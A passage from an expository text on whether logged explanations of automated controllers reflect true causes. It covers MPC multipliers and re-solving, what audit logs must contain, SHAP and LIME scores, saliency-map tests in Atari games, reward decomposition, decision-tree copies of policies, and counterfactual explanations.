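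The result depends on the scaling, and Siang and O'Connor acknowledge that several normalizations are valid. They evaluated real controllers with up to 65 manipulated and 65 controlled variables, and found that dividing by the largest negative entry gave the pairings that most consistently made engineering sense. They relied on engineers' judgment because such pairings have no accepted ground truth. That is a reasonable way to build a useful display, but it favors pairings that seem plausible to engineers.

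The pairings can also change when the action does not. In the example with M1 and M2, changing the second price from 0.1 to −0.1 leaves the program's moves exactly the same, but M1 is now paired with C2 and M2 with C1. The pairing therefore describes how costs and limits are connected at the optimum, not what would have changed the action.

A controller's pairings of manipulated variables with limits work well as an alarm. Siang and O'Connor computed these pairings for every minute of 200 days, for a controller with 30 manipulated and 63 controlled variables. One manipulated variable was paired with the same limit 99.4% of the time. Another was at its own lower limit for more than half the period, which they said was worth investigating. To decide whether such a pattern is a fault, engineers need to know what the designers intended, because even a very frequent pairing may be the wrong one.

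### When the solver breaks a tie

Siang and O'Connor assume that the solution is non-degenerate, which rules out ties between plans. In the heater example, plans can tie if heat costs 1 in both hours. The room still needs 2 degrees of heating in total, and the heater can still deliver at most 1.5 per hour, so delivering any amount between 0.5 and 1.5 now and the rest later costs 2.

The temperature limit has a multiplier of 1 in each of these plans, and all other multipliers are zero. The log therefore shows why the controller supplies 2 degrees of heat, but not why the heater is at 0.5 now instead of 1.5, which depends on the solver's method. A solver that moves from corner to corner of the permitted region will return one of the two extremes, while one that moves through the interior will usually end up near the middle.

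An active limit with a zero multiplier suggests a tie but doesn't prove one. *An improved multi-parametric programming algorithm for flux balance analysis of metabolic networks* (2018) criticizes earlier work for treating this kind of degeneracy in the multipliers as equivalent to having several optimal solutions, when it is only a necessary condition. An auditor can settle the question by fixing the total cost at its optimum and solving for the smallest and largest amounts of heating now. Here they are 0.5 and 1.5 degrees, so optimal plans can differ by a full degree in how much they heat now.

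Exact ties may be rare with real prices, but near ties have much the same effect. If heat costs 1.01 now and 1 later, the plan that heats by 1.5 now costs only 0.5% more than the best one. A solver that stops within 1% of the optimum, like the one in the Brussels house, could return either plan. Engineers often add a small penalty on large actions, which removes the tie and splits the heating evenly. The penalty then causes the even split, even if it adds very little to the bill.

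### Solving the problem again

The strongest test for an MPC controller is to change one item in the logged problem and solve it again:

effect = first action in the logged problem − first action in the edited problem

This applies the intervention from the heater table to a real log. Unlike a multiplier, it measures the effect on the action itself. It also works for forecasts and weights, and for changes of any size.

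The auditor should first solve the logged problem unchanged. If the result differs from the action the controller took, something is missing from the log, and later comparisons will mix the effect of any edit with the effect of the missing item. The auditor should then edit the problem, for example by using a milder forecast for the second hour or a lower temperature limit. Removing a limit shows whether it affected the action, while changing it slightly shows how sensitive the action is to it.

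Naagarajan and colleagues use multipliers only to identify a candidate limit, then solve again without it. They count the limit as a cause if the original action is no longer one of the optimal actions. This test keeps ties between optimal plans from making an irrelevant limit look like a cause. With equal prices, for example, deleting the first-hour temperature limit might make the solver switch from one extreme plan to the other, raising the current heating from 0.5 to 1.5. The limit would not count as a cause, because the original action would still be optimal.

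Solving again takes computing time, which is one reason to learn explanations instead. Lee and Mitrai trained a neural network on 8,500 solved problems for a chemical reactor, then searched for the parts of each problem that most affected the network's prediction. For the first flow setting in one test problem, the limit on how fast the flow may rise scored 0.90 and the limit on how fast it may fall scored 0.85, but only the limit on falling was active. They stress that their method explains the network, not the solver, and that no "correct" explanation exists to check it against. Deleting each limit and solving again would at least show which affects the solver's answer.

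### What the log must contain

An auditor can only repeat a calculation whose inputs survive. A list of active constraints is not enough.

| Field | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| State estimate | The plan starts from this estimate, which may differ from the raw sensor readings |
| Forecast as received | A forecast downloaded later may have been revised |
| Prices and weights | They settle every trade-off between aims |
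| Limits in force | An operator may have tightened one by hand |
| Model version and parameters | A recalibrated model predicts different temperatures |
| Solver version, tolerances and number of iterations | Ties and unfinished searches depend on them |
| Starting point and previous action | The search may end elsewhere from another start, and some costs penalize a change from the previous action |
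| Fallback mode | The action may not have come from the original problem |

The number of iterations is more useful to an auditor than the time limit. A solver that stops after two seconds completes more iterations on a faster computer, so the auditor's machine may find a better plan than the controller did.

Fallback modes matter most in emergencies. Lee gives the example of a cart that approaches a wall at 1 metre per second and can brake at no more than 2 metres per second squared, so it needs at least 0.25 metres to stop. If only 0.15 metres remain before the clearance limit, no plan satisfies the constraints, and some rule other than the optimization must choose the action.

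*Algorithms for Finding Compatible Constraints in Receding-Horizon Control of Dynamical Systems* (2023) proposes one such rule. When the limits conflict, the controller scores the optional ones by their multipliers, drops the one with the highest score and tries again until a plan exists. The multiplier is a cause of the action because its size determines which limit the controller gives up. If the log contains only the final problem, the auditor will find a plan that respects every listed limit, but no record of any that were dropped.

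### Duplicate limits and local optima

Multipliers are ambiguous when limits overlap. Suppose a landlord's rule and a tenant's setting both require 18 degrees at the end of the second hour. The two multipliers must add up to 2, but the solver may return 2 and 0, 0 and 2, or any other split. For the same action, one log might list the landlord's rule as the reason for heating and another the tenant's setting. *An O(log N) Parallel Algorithm for Newton Step Computation in Model Predictive Control* (2014) addresses a similar ambiguity. It divides an MPC problem into pieces for several processors, and where a piece has non-unique multipliers, it needs an extra procedure to choose the ones that fit the original problem.

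If the auditor removes one limit and solves again, the heating stays the same because the other limit still requires 18 degrees. Each limit backs up the other, like the two sensors in the earlier example, so the auditor has to remove both together to see that they matter. Naagarajan and colleagues estimate that non-unique multipliers affect 1% to 2% of convex scenarios.

In non-convex problems, a plan can also satisfy the KKT conditions without being the best one. Lee gives the example of minimizing the horizontal coordinate of a point on a circle. The leftmost and rightmost points both satisfy the conditions, although one is the minimum and the other the maximum. A single solution may also split into separate ones as circumstances change. *Real-Time Algorithms for Model Predictive Control of Hybrid Dynamical Systems* (2026), on systems that combine smooth motion with abrupt switches, describes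 a problem that has one solution, (0, 0), when a parameter *p* is negative and two, (0, *p*) and (*p*, 0), when *p* is positive.

When a robot can pass an obstacle on either side, the obstacle limit explains why it leaves the straight path, but the side it takes may depend only on where the solver began its search. An auditor who edits the problem and solves it again from another starting point may see the robot switch sides and mistakenly attribute the switch to the edit. Even from the same starting point, the test shows only what caused the action given the local solution the solver was converging toward.

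### Limits hidden in the cost

The greenhouse controller studied by Naagarajan and colleagues has hard temperature limits of 14 and 30 °C, but its comfort range of 18 to 26 °C is enforced only through penalties in the objective function. The comfort range therefore has no multipliers, and the list of active constraints can be empty on a cold morning even when the comfort penalty is the only reason for the heating. The auditor can still test the penalty's effect by removing it from the objective function and solving again.

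Engineers can also write a soft limit by adding a variable for the shortfall in degrees and penalizing each degree. A multiplier then exists, but it can never exceed the penalty. In the soft version of the heater example, where the penalty was 3 per degree, the multiplier is 2 when the present price is 2, but only 3 when the price is 4. At the higher price the controller gave up half a degree, yet the entry "comfort limit, multiplier 3" may look like strong evidence that it protected comfort. The log should therefore include the shortfall as well.

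### Unfinished searches

Controllers for fast machines often don't have time to compute an exact solution. Lee describes a humanoid robot controller that runs one iteration of its main optimization method at each update. To save computation, it also enforces joint torque limits only at the first two steps of the plan. A limit in the design documents may therefore be missing from most of the problem the robot solves.

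Suppose the heater's solver starts from a plan of 1 degree in each hour and runs out of time at 0.8 now and 1.2 later. The second-hour heater limit is not active in this plan, so the log would list only the temperature limit. An auditor who solves the problem to completion gets 0.5 now. The extra 0.3 comes from the starting point and the early stop, not from the prices or limits. Lee recommends monitoring solver residuals, which measure how far the returned plan is from satisfying the optimality conditions. An auditor should not rely on the multipliers when the residual is large.

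### A faithful record of a false belief

Unlike these problems, an error in the controller's model does not stop the log from giving the real cause of an action. Suppose the heater's model predicts a loss of 2.5 degrees in the second hour, but new windows have cut the true loss to 1.5. The log entry "a cold second hour is coming" is still faithful, because that prediction caused the controller to heat now. Solving the optimization again with a loss of 1.5 confirms this, since the controller then does not heat now.

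If the controller's model is wrong, the same test still shows what the controller would have done with a different forecast, but not what would have happened in the room without the heating, because that answer also comes from the faulty model. Naagarajan and colleagues warn that a large model mismatch can invalidate their checks, which rely partly on predicted violations.

The auditor has to compare predictions with later measurements to find the error. Lee suggests logging the difference between each new state estimate and the prediction made one step earlier. In the heater example, this difference is zero after the first hour because the model got that hour's loss right. The difference appears only at the end of the second hour, when the room is at 19 degrees instead of the predicted 18. Errors in the state estimate can affect the controller in a similar way, and Lee notes that they can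 change which limits are active.

### Who chose the weights

The log records the weights as numbers, and these strongly affect what the controller does. In the soft version of the heater example, halving the penalty for a shortfall from 3 to 1.5 would stop the heating now and let the room end at 17.5. Solving the problem again with the lower penalty shows that the penalty is a cause of the heating, but not whether an engineer set it at 3 after tenants complained, copied it from another building or left a default in place.

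Siang and O'Connor list incorrectly configured costs among the main reasons why plant staff override or switch off their controllers. A controller with an incorrect cost will apply it consistently, and every entry in its log will be accurate. To establish that the cost is wrong, an investigator needs the design documents and a dated record, written by the people responsible, of who changed each weight and why.

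## Feature scores, value breakdowns and copied policies

A trained policy has no constraints or multipliers to log, so the record of its reasons usually comes from a separate tool. The tool may score the policy's inputs, split its expected reward into parts, or fit a simpler copy of the policy.

### Saliency maps, LIME and SHAP

A feature score rates how much one input mattered to an action. For an image, the scores form a saliency map, a heatmap laid over the picture. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) describes four kinds. Jacobian maps show how fast the network's output changes with each pixel. Perturbation maps show how the output changes when each small region is blurred in turn, and object maps show how it changes when a whole object, such as a ball, is painted over in the background colour. Attention maps show weights that the network uses to focus on parts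 of the image.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) and SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) work with any kind of input. LIME makes many altered versions of the current state, runs the policy on each and fits a linear formula to the results, giving more weight to versions close to the original. The formula's coefficients are the feature scores. SHAP starts from a baseline state and switches the inputs to their actual values one at a time. An input's score is its average effect on the output over every possible order.

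In the earlier heating policy with two sensors, when both sensors read cold at night, they together contribute 0.8 to the score for heating, and the hour contributes 0.2. With a warm day as the baseline, SHAP gives each sensor 0.4 and the hour 0.2. This is because SHAP averages over the orders in which the inputs can be added, and whichever sensor is added first contributes 0.8 while the other contributes nothing. SHAP can therefore divide the credit between redundant causes.

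LIME's scores for the same policy on the same night depend on how it weights its samples. If it replaces each reading independently in half of the weighted sample, it also gives each sensor 0.4 and the hour 0.2. If it replaces each reading in only a tenth, each sensor gets 0.08 and the hour, still at 0.2, becomes the top reason.

Exact SHAP scores require a run for every combination of actual and baseline values, or about 134 million runs for the 27 inputs of the Brussels house. Practical tools therefore approximate the scores. *TalkToAgent* (2025), for example, scores state variables with DeepSHAP, a faster version for neural networks.

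### The tunnel in Breakout

In the Atari game Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. A tunnel through the wall lets the ball reach the top layers. Saliency maps of trained agents can be bright around the tunnel, which fits a popular story that the agents learn to aim at it.

Atrey and colleagues tested this explanation with ToyBox, a version of the Atari games in which researchers can set the positions of objects directly. Moving the bricks in ToyBox produces a valid frame, whereas blurring pixels can produce an image that the game would never display. They mirrored the wall so that the tunnel was on the other side. If the map was bright because the agent recognized a tunnel, the bright patch should have moved with it. The pattern did not move with the tunnel, even when they mirrored the ball and paddle as well. Saliency on the tunnel also weakened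 when they shifted the bricks left and strengthened when they shifted them right.

This refutes the claim that the agent looks for tunnels wherever they are. The experiment measured the map and not where the agent sent the ball, so the agent may still respond to a tunnel in the usual place.

Two further experiments used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as bright on the map as the player's figure, which suggested that the agent used the score to guide its route. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed number in four ways: resetting it to zero at intervals, replacing it with random numbers, fixing it, or making it count down from 3,000. The changes reduced the agent's reward to different degrees, so the score affected its play, but the brightness stayed close to the original pattern in every case. Correlations between the change in brightness and the change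 in reward ranged from 0.041 to 0.274, and all but one were statistically insignificant. The map therefore showed that the score was relevant to the agent's play, but not how the agent used it.

The other Amidar hypothesis was that enemies become more salient as they approach, because the agent has learned to avoid them. Over 1,000 frames of ordinary play, one of the five enemies fitted this hypothesis, with a correlation of −0.275 between distance and saliency, while another showed a weaker correlation in the opposite direction. When the researchers moved the enemies directly, all five correlations were between −0.063 and 0.039.

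These experiments covered one type of agent in two games. Atrey and colleagues also surveyed 90 papers for claims about agents' behaviour that relied on saliency maps. They found 46 such claims in 11 papers, and only 3 of the claims had further experimental support. For one of those three, the support was just more saliency maps from additional runs. Some claims could not be tested at all, such as one that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

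### Later tests of feature scores

Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) argue in *A Differentiable Atari VCS* that the gap remains because researchers rarely know the true mechanism and so can't check an explanation against it. They note that one earlier study verified its saliency maps only for a feature the researchers had inserted themselves, and that another compared its maps with human eye movements.

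They rebuilt the Atari console in software that lets researchers compute gradients, which many scoring methods need. The two versions reproduce the memory and screen of all 64 supported games exactly, so anyone can now check whether a scoring method recovers the known route from the joystick to the screen. A method that fails this check would be hard to trust on a neural policy that plays on the console. Because the check doesn't cover the policy itself, a method that passes would still need testing there.

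*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares SHAP scores with the effects of changing 116 internal features of a model. SHAP's ranking of which features mattered correlated with the measured effects at about 0.26 to 0.28. SHAP also predicted whether each feature would push the output up or down, but no more accurately than chance could explain. The study did not examine controllers, but the difference between a feature's importance and its direction matters for their logs. An entry that gives outdoor temperature a high score does not show whether the cold turned the heater up or down.

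### When the cause is a forecast

Even accurate scores cover only the listed inputs. In the MPC heater example, the controller adds 0.5 degrees now because the room is at 19 degrees and the forecast loss for the second hour is 2.5. Suppose the baseline is a room at 20 degrees with a forecast loss of 2.0, where the controller would not heat now. If both the temperature and the forecast are inputs, SHAP gives each of them 0.25. If only the present state is scored and the forecast stays at 2.5 in the background, the room temperature gets the whole 0.5 and the forecast does not appear.

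Allamaa, Patrinos and Son (2025), in *ExAMPC*, applied SHAP to a predictive controller that plans a simulated racing car's steering and throttle 7 seconds ahead. They used one lap of data to train a random forest, a collection of decision trees, to imitate the controller's plans, then computed SHAP scores for the forest. The influences they report on steering and throttle are current measurements, such as speed, steering angle and turning rate.

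They also found that braking goes with faster steering, which they attribute to the car entering corners at reduced speed. If so, the bend ahead probably causes both, like the low pressure in the barometer example. The bend gets no score because it is not among these measurements. The scores also describe the forest rather than the solver. An auditor with the full log could remove the bend from the optimization problem and solve it again.

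Feature scores can also be uninformative for a policy that has no explicit forecast. *CrystalBox* (Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska, 2024) examines a controller that chooses the picture quality for each few seconds of streamed video. The controller chose medium quality in one state and high quality in another with a similar history. LIME listed essentially the same top features for both choices in both states: recent transmission times, the sizes of recent pieces of video, and the amount already downloaded.

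Patel and colleagues conclude that an explanation must describe the consequences the controller is optimizing for. That would help an operator, who wants to know whether the video is likely to stall. But the policy chooses using only its inputs, so some difference between the two histories must have changed its preference, and LIME's list is too coarse to show which one.

### Values that choose the action

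A Q-value is the total future reward that a controller can expect after taking an action, usually with later rewards counting for less. Rewards are often sums, such as a comfort penalty plus an electricity cost, and Q-values can be split in the same way. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, train controllers that estimate a separate value for each part and choose the action with the highest total:

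chosen action = the action *a* that maximizes *Q*₁(*s*, *a*) + *Q*₂(*s*, *a*) + … + *Q*ₘ(*s*, *a*)

Here *s* is the current state and *m* is the number of reward types. The following invented values are for a heater that can heat now or wait.

| Reward type | Heat now | Wait | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | −1.0 | −4.0 | +3.0 |
| Frost protection | 0 | −2.0 | +2.0 |
| Electricity | −5.2 | −2.0 | −3.2 |
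| Wear on the compressor | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Total | −6.7 | −8.2 | +1.5 |

To shorten such a table, Juozapaitis and colleagues look for the smallest set of advantages that outweighs the total of all the disadvantages. The disadvantages of heating add up to 3.5, so comfort alone is not enough and the explanation must include frost protection. They also list the fewest disadvantages needed to show that every advantage in the set is necessary. Here electricity is sufficient, because its disadvantage of 3.2 outweighs comfort alone.

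This kind of controller uses the logged numbers to decide what to do. If someone sets the advantage for frost protection to zero, the total difference becomes −0.5 and the controller waits.

The numbers can still be inaccurate forecasts. An older training method, the hybrid reward architecture (HRA), trains each value as though its own reward type will determine every later action. Juozapaitis and colleagues tried it in a small grid world with treasure, gold and cliffs. Directly below the treasure, the agent kept walking into a wall until time ran out. Its gold value for walking into the wall was based on collecting the gold afterwards, whereas collecting the treasure would have ended the game. The mistaken gold value caused the behaviour, so a log entry reporting it would be faithful.

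They fix this by working out which action has the highest total in the next state, then updating every part on the assumption that the controller will take that action. They proved that the values become correct with enough training when the controller stores them in a table. The proof does not cover neural networks, but when they used one in their grid-world experiment, the error fell almost to zero.

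*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) uses HRA for its explanations and reports that agents in a driving simulation learned roughly as well with it as without it. Juozapaitis and colleagues point out that HRA's separate values can misrepresent the controller's future even when the controller performs well, so the driving results don't show that those values are accurate.

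Many controllers with continuous actions use value estimates only to train a separate policy network, which then chooses actions without using them. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, splits such controllers' value estimates into components. A record of these components describes what shaped the policy, but changing one after training would not change the action.

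A reward type can also contribute a large value without affecting the choice, for example by adding 100 to the value of every possible action. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore measure a part's influence by removing it and comparing how the remaining values would shift the action. This is closer than the values alone to what an auditor wants to know, which is what caused an action, but it describes a training step rather than the finished policy's calculation.

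### Values predicted afterwards

CrystalBox does not change the controller. It runs the policy on recorded network conditions and logs the rewards that follow. It then trains a second neural network to predict each part of the future reward for any state and action. This predictor estimated that high quality would cause more stalling in the state where the streaming controller chose medium quality, but not in the other state.

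An operator can use this answer, but the controller never received those predictions, so changing a predicted stalling penalty would not change the picture quality. The predictor takes some of the policy's internal signals as input, which helps it learn, but its output does not affect the action. Patel and colleagues measure fidelity as the distance between predicted and observed rewards on held-out recordings. A low error means that the explanation describes the likely consequences well, but the policy could have chosen medium quality by a simple rule, such as avoiding high quality after a slow download, and the explanation would look the same.

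In *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues instead train "influence predictors" alongside the policy. Each predictor follows one source of reward, such as a goal or a dangerous object. The system compares the agent's route with an alternative suggested by the user and describes the difference in a sentence, for example that another route passes close to dangerous blue obstacles.

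The predictors are "outside the black box", in the paper's words, so the researchers tested how well the predictors matched the policy. When they subtracted each action's negative influences from its positive ones and chose the action with the highest result, it was the policy's action 72% of the time. A classifier trained on the same influences reached 76%. Agreement was 83% in states where at least one influence was above a set threshold, and higher at stricter thresholds.

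These figures show that the influences predict many actions, but not that they cause those actions. The training rule also shares a weakness with HRA, because it trains each predictor as if later actions will serve that predictor's own source of reward. The predictor for a staircase therefore estimates how much the staircase would matter to an agent that headed for it, even if the real agent would walk away.

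In a study with 81 participants, 86% of those who read the explanations correctly predicted the agent's route in both test rounds, compared with 55% of those who received no explanation. The figure was 63% for those shown heatmaps and 67% for those shown plain Q-values, but the explanations' advantage over these was not statistically significant.

### Copying a policy into a tree

VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced, turns a neural policy into a decision tree. It repeats four steps and keeps the best tree:

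1. Run the latest tree, or the network in the first round, and collect the states it reaches.
2. Label each state with the action the network would take.
3. Draw a sample from all the states collected so far, favouring those where a wrong action would cost the most reward.
4. Fit a new tree to the sample.

The weighting in the third step keeps the trees small. In Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score, while a version without the weighting needed 7,967. The weighting also means that VIPER optimizes for good performance more than for a complete copy. Bastani and colleagues construct a task in which a policy that differs from the best one at a single step gets no reward, while another that differs at almost every step gets nearly the maximum.

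The Pong tree cannot be a literal account of the network's reasoning, because the network received images of the screen, while the tree received seven numbers, including the ball's position and velocity. A branch that tests the ball's velocity explains the tree's move, but it does not show whether the network computed anything similar.

In a simpler version of Pong, VIPER produced a tree of 31 nodes that played perfectly in trial games. A program for checking logical formulas then found that the tree's paddle could swing back and forth and miss when the ball started near the edge. The original network did not have this fault. Anyone using the tree to explain the network would have wrongly attributed the fault to the network, and could also have missed a fault that only the network had.

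### Installing the tree

If the tree itself plays the game, the fault is in the controller, and the tree's rules explain its moves exactly. Bastani and colleagues repaired the tree by adding one rule at the top, then proved in under five seconds that it would never lose. Proofs about neural networks are much harder. Checking how far the inputs could change before the full Pong tree changed its move took less than three seconds per state. The same kind of check on a network took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of five states and had not finished after an hour for the fifth.

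In *Explainable reinforcement learning for powertrain control engineering*, Laflamme, Doppler and colleagues (2025) applied a similar method to an automatic gearbox. Car makers have to follow a software safety standard that does not cover machine learning, so they converted a neural policy into a tree and then into a table of 30 entries. An engineer can look up the gear for any combination of vehicle speed, engine speed and pedal position.

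| Controller | Fuel economy, miles per gallon | Speed-tracking faults |
|---|---|---|
| Neural policy | 46.50 | 8 |
| Small tree | 40.88 | 0 |
| Existing shift map | 38.76 | 8 |

On the test cycle used for training, the tree kept only about a quarter of the network's fuel saving over the existing map, though it followed the required speed more closely. Larger trees generally came closer to the networks they copied but produced larger tables.

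Laflamme and colleagues also found an odd entry by reading the table. At high engine speed and light pedal pressure, the table selected fifth gear for a fast-moving car. The network and the existing map both stayed in eighth at that point in the test. Engineers could change the entry to 8 and run the test again. In a car that uses the table, "engine speed above 3,667, so fifth gear" is the true cause of the shift, but it does not explain why the table contains that rule. The researchers attribute the rule to the small size of the tree.

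Using a decision tree as the controller makes the most sense when a few meaningful inputs describe the situation and the loss of performance is acceptable. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that a copied tree performs poorly if it cannot approximate the original policy well, and proposes learning a tree policy directly. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best balance of size and performance.

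VIPER's tree for a simulated running robot had 9,757 nodes. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) observes that people cannot work through the decisions of very deep trees themselves. To check a single action, however, an auditor needs only the tests along one path. The Pong trees were at most 16 levels deep, so the record of each move can be short even when a tree has hundreds of nodes.

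A faithful tree may also be a worse controller. If an engineer installed the earlier "heat at night" copy as the controller, "it is night" would become the true reason for heating, but the house would go unheated during the day, even in frost.

### Hypotheses and faults

Defenders of these tools can accept most of the criticism, because a tool for deciding where to look does not have to be right every time. Atrey and colleagues themselves recommend saliency maps for exploration. They propose that researchers write down which objects are salient, what the agent has supposedly learned about them and what behaviour should follow, and then change the game to test that prediction.

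CrystalBox helped explain why a controller lowered picture quality even when conditions seemed good. Its predictions pointed to the penalty for stalling, which had a weight of 100 in the reward. With weights of 25 and 10, such drops were rarer and the predictor attributed fewer of them to stalling. MacGlashan and colleagues applied their influence measure to a simulated two-legged robot that had stopped making progress at an obstacle. They found that the penalty for falling had come to dominate its decisions, and suggested that the robot might need more exploration in training to learn a way over.

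Allamaa and colleagues compared SHAP scores with controller weights they had set themselves. For a parking controller, they trained a model to predict the objective value of the MPC's best plan, then used SHAP to score the model's inputs. When they raised the controller's weight on speed errors from 3.1 to 20, speed error scored as more influential. When they raised the weights on position and heading errors, the car's distance from its path became the dominant input. An engineer who did not know the weights could have used the scores to guess which errors the controller penalized most, then checked the guess against the code.

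## Counterfactual explanations of learned policies

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have to differ for a policy to act differently, for example "the car would not have braked if the lane had been clear". Feature scores rank the policy's inputs but do not provide this information. People also use the term "counterfactual explanation" in a different sense, for statements about what would have happened after a different action.

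Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, give the example of a walking robot whose left turn is explained by saying that it would have fallen into a hole if it had gone straight. That may be a good reason to turn left, but it does not show that the hole made the robot turn, because a robot that always turns left at that spot would avoid the hole too. To find out whether the hole mattered, someone has to fill it in and see whether the robot still turns.

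### Three questions about one action

Suppose a car with a learned policy brakes behind a truck. An investigator could ask any of these questions:

| Question | What changes | How to compute the answer |
|---|---|---|
| What would have to differ for the car not to brake? | The state | Run the policy on similar states |
| What tends to happen if the car does not brake here? | The action | Run a simulator many times, with new chance events each time |
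| What would have happened this time if the car had not braked? | The action | Run a causal model with the same chance events |

Only the question about the state concerns the cause of the braking. The other two concern its consequences, which a learned policy may never have computed. An MPC controller predicts consequences when it acts, so an auditor can test their influence on the action by solving the controller's optimization problem again.

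### Searching for a state that changes the action

Elashkin and Grumberg (2025), in *STACHE*, compute the answer exactly for small problems in which each state is a list of separate factors. They measure how far apart two states are:

distance = total change in the numerical factors + number of categorical factors that differ

The search runs the policy on every state one step from the actual one, then on every state two steps away, and so on until the action changes. It returns all the states at that smallest distance where the policy acts differently.

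In one test, a simulated taxi was in the same square as its passenger, and the trained policy picked the passenger up. Moving the taxi one square away or the passenger to another stop changed the action. Changing the destination left the action unchanged for two of the three alternatives. These results support a log entry such as "picking up because the passenger is here". But they depend on how people divide the state into factors, because a different division can change which state is nearest to the original.

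Larger problems need approximate methods. Gajcin and colleagues compared four of them on a policy that moves bikes between five simulated docking stations. The policy receives 38 features, including bike counts, shortages and the weather, and chooses where to collect bikes, where to take them and how many to move. One method, GANterfactual-RL, trains a neural network to alter a state so that the policy acts differently. The other three are versions of RACCER, which searches the simulator for states that a different sequence of actions could lead to, or could have led to. Each method found a counterfactual for 99 of the 100 states tested.

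| Method | Answers that were possible states | Features changed | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | 82% | 69% | Under a millisecond, after hours of training |
| RACCER, tree search | 100% | 31% | 191 seconds |
| RACCER-Advance, from the present state | 100% | 57% | 35 seconds |
| RACCER-Rewind, from an earlier state | 100% | 59% | 71 seconds |

Even the tree search changed about 12 of the 38 features at once. The policy acts differently in the new state, but the explanation does not show which of the changes caused this. An auditor could narrow them down by restoring the original values one at a time and rerunning the policy.

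### Trying another action

To find out where another action leads, an engineer loads the state into a simulator, forces the other action once and lets the policy continue from there. If the simulator includes chance events, the engineer repeats the run many times and compares averages:

advantage of the chosen action = average reward after it − average reward after the alternative

A positive result shows that the policy chose well, at least in the simulator, but not why it made that choice. A policy that brakes at random will get a positive result whenever braking happens to prevent a collision.

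With continuous actions, such as insulin doses, there are infinitely many alternatives. Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, look for a sequence of doses that earns more reward than the recorded one and differs from it as little as possible. They define the difference as

distance = sum over all steps of |recorded dose − new dose| ÷ (|recorded dose| + δ)

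The small constant δ prevents division by zero. A given change counts for more when the recorded dose was small. The method finds good alternatives by training a second policy whose reward is the usual reward minus a penalty for this distance.

In one simulated hour, a patient's recorded doses earned a reward of 12.8 for keeping blood glucose near its target. The best alternative earned 13.7 and followed a fixed rule, of the kind a doctor might set, to inject 0.03 units whenever glucose fell below 100 mg/dL. The comparison could help a doctor improve the treatment, but it gives no information about why the original policy chose its doses.

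In tests on insulin control and a spacecraft-landing game, Dong and colleagues' method improved on 50 to 80% of recorded sequences in at least one of several attempts (AIhub, *Exploring counterfactuals in continuous-action reinforcement learning*, 2025). The test sets were small, with 18 sequences for insulin and 12 for the spacecraft.

In the landing game, the method succeeded for 81% of sequences, but rerunning the original policy also beat the recorded result for 61%. A better result in a new run may therefore come from luck rather than the changed actions. A stricter measure counted the cases where the gain in reward, relative to the gain from rerunning the original policy, outweighed the extra change in the actions. For a single diabetes patient, 67% of cases met this standard. That fell to zero when the method had to leave the dose to the original policy whenever glucose was below 100.

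### Keeping the same chance events

To remove luck from the comparison, the alternative has to face the same chance events as the original. This requires a structural causal model, a set of equations that computes each variable from its causes and some random noise:

next state = *f*(state, action, noise)

In *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, Oberst and Sontag (2019) work out which noise values are compatible with what happened, replace the action, and run the model's equations forward with those values.

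The difficulty is that data cannot determine *f*, even when every probability is known. Oberst and Sontag give an example with four possible outcomes, here called A to D:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action taken | 25% | 25% | 30% | 20% |
| Other action | 0% | 25% | 25% | 50% |

Suppose B happened. One possible model draws a number between 0 and 1 and divides that range among the outcomes in the order A, B, C, D. Since B happened, the number was between 0.25 and 0.5. With the other action, that part of the range belongs to C, so C would have happened. In a second model that uses the order A, B, D, C, D would have happened instead. Both models give the probabilities in the table, so no experiment could show which is right.

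Oberst and Sontag therefore add an assumption. Their model draws a separate random number *g* for each outcome, from a distribution called the Gumbel distribution, and keeps these numbers when the action changes:

outcome = the *j* with the largest value of log *p*ⱼ + *g*ⱼ

Here *p*ⱼ is the probability of outcome *j* under the action in question. The result can switch from B to another outcome only if the other action raises that outcome's probability by a larger factor than B's. This rules out C, which became less likely while B's probability stayed the same. With the numbers in the table, the model gives a 77% chance that B would still have happened and a 23% chance of D. The assumption is reasonable, but data cannot confirm it.

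They tested the approach on simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They trained a policy on 1,000 patient records that omitted glucose levels and diabetes status. By standard estimates, this policy was better than the one used to treat the patients, but it was worse. The counterfactuals also made the learned policy look better than it was. In 10% of the records, the patient had died but the model predicted that the learned policy would probably have saved them.

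These cases still helped to find the fault. In one, the counterfactual was false about the patient, but it led a reviewer to the full record, which showed that the learned policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. The policy had learned that stopping treatment usually leads to discharge when the other vital signs are normal.

### True statements that mislead

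When a counterfactual state is found by running the policy itself, the policy will choose the other action if it receives that state. The explanation is therefore true of the policy and does not depend on a model of chance or a simplified copy of the policy, but readers can still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

A counterfactual explanation may be one of many for the same action. STACHE lists every nearest state that changes the action, but all four methods in the bike study returned only one answer per state, which a reader may mistake for the whole reason. *BXRL* (2026) describes the same problem in a method that searches for the smallest policy change that would bring performance to a chosen level. Several changes can be equally small, and which one the method finds may depend on where the search starts.

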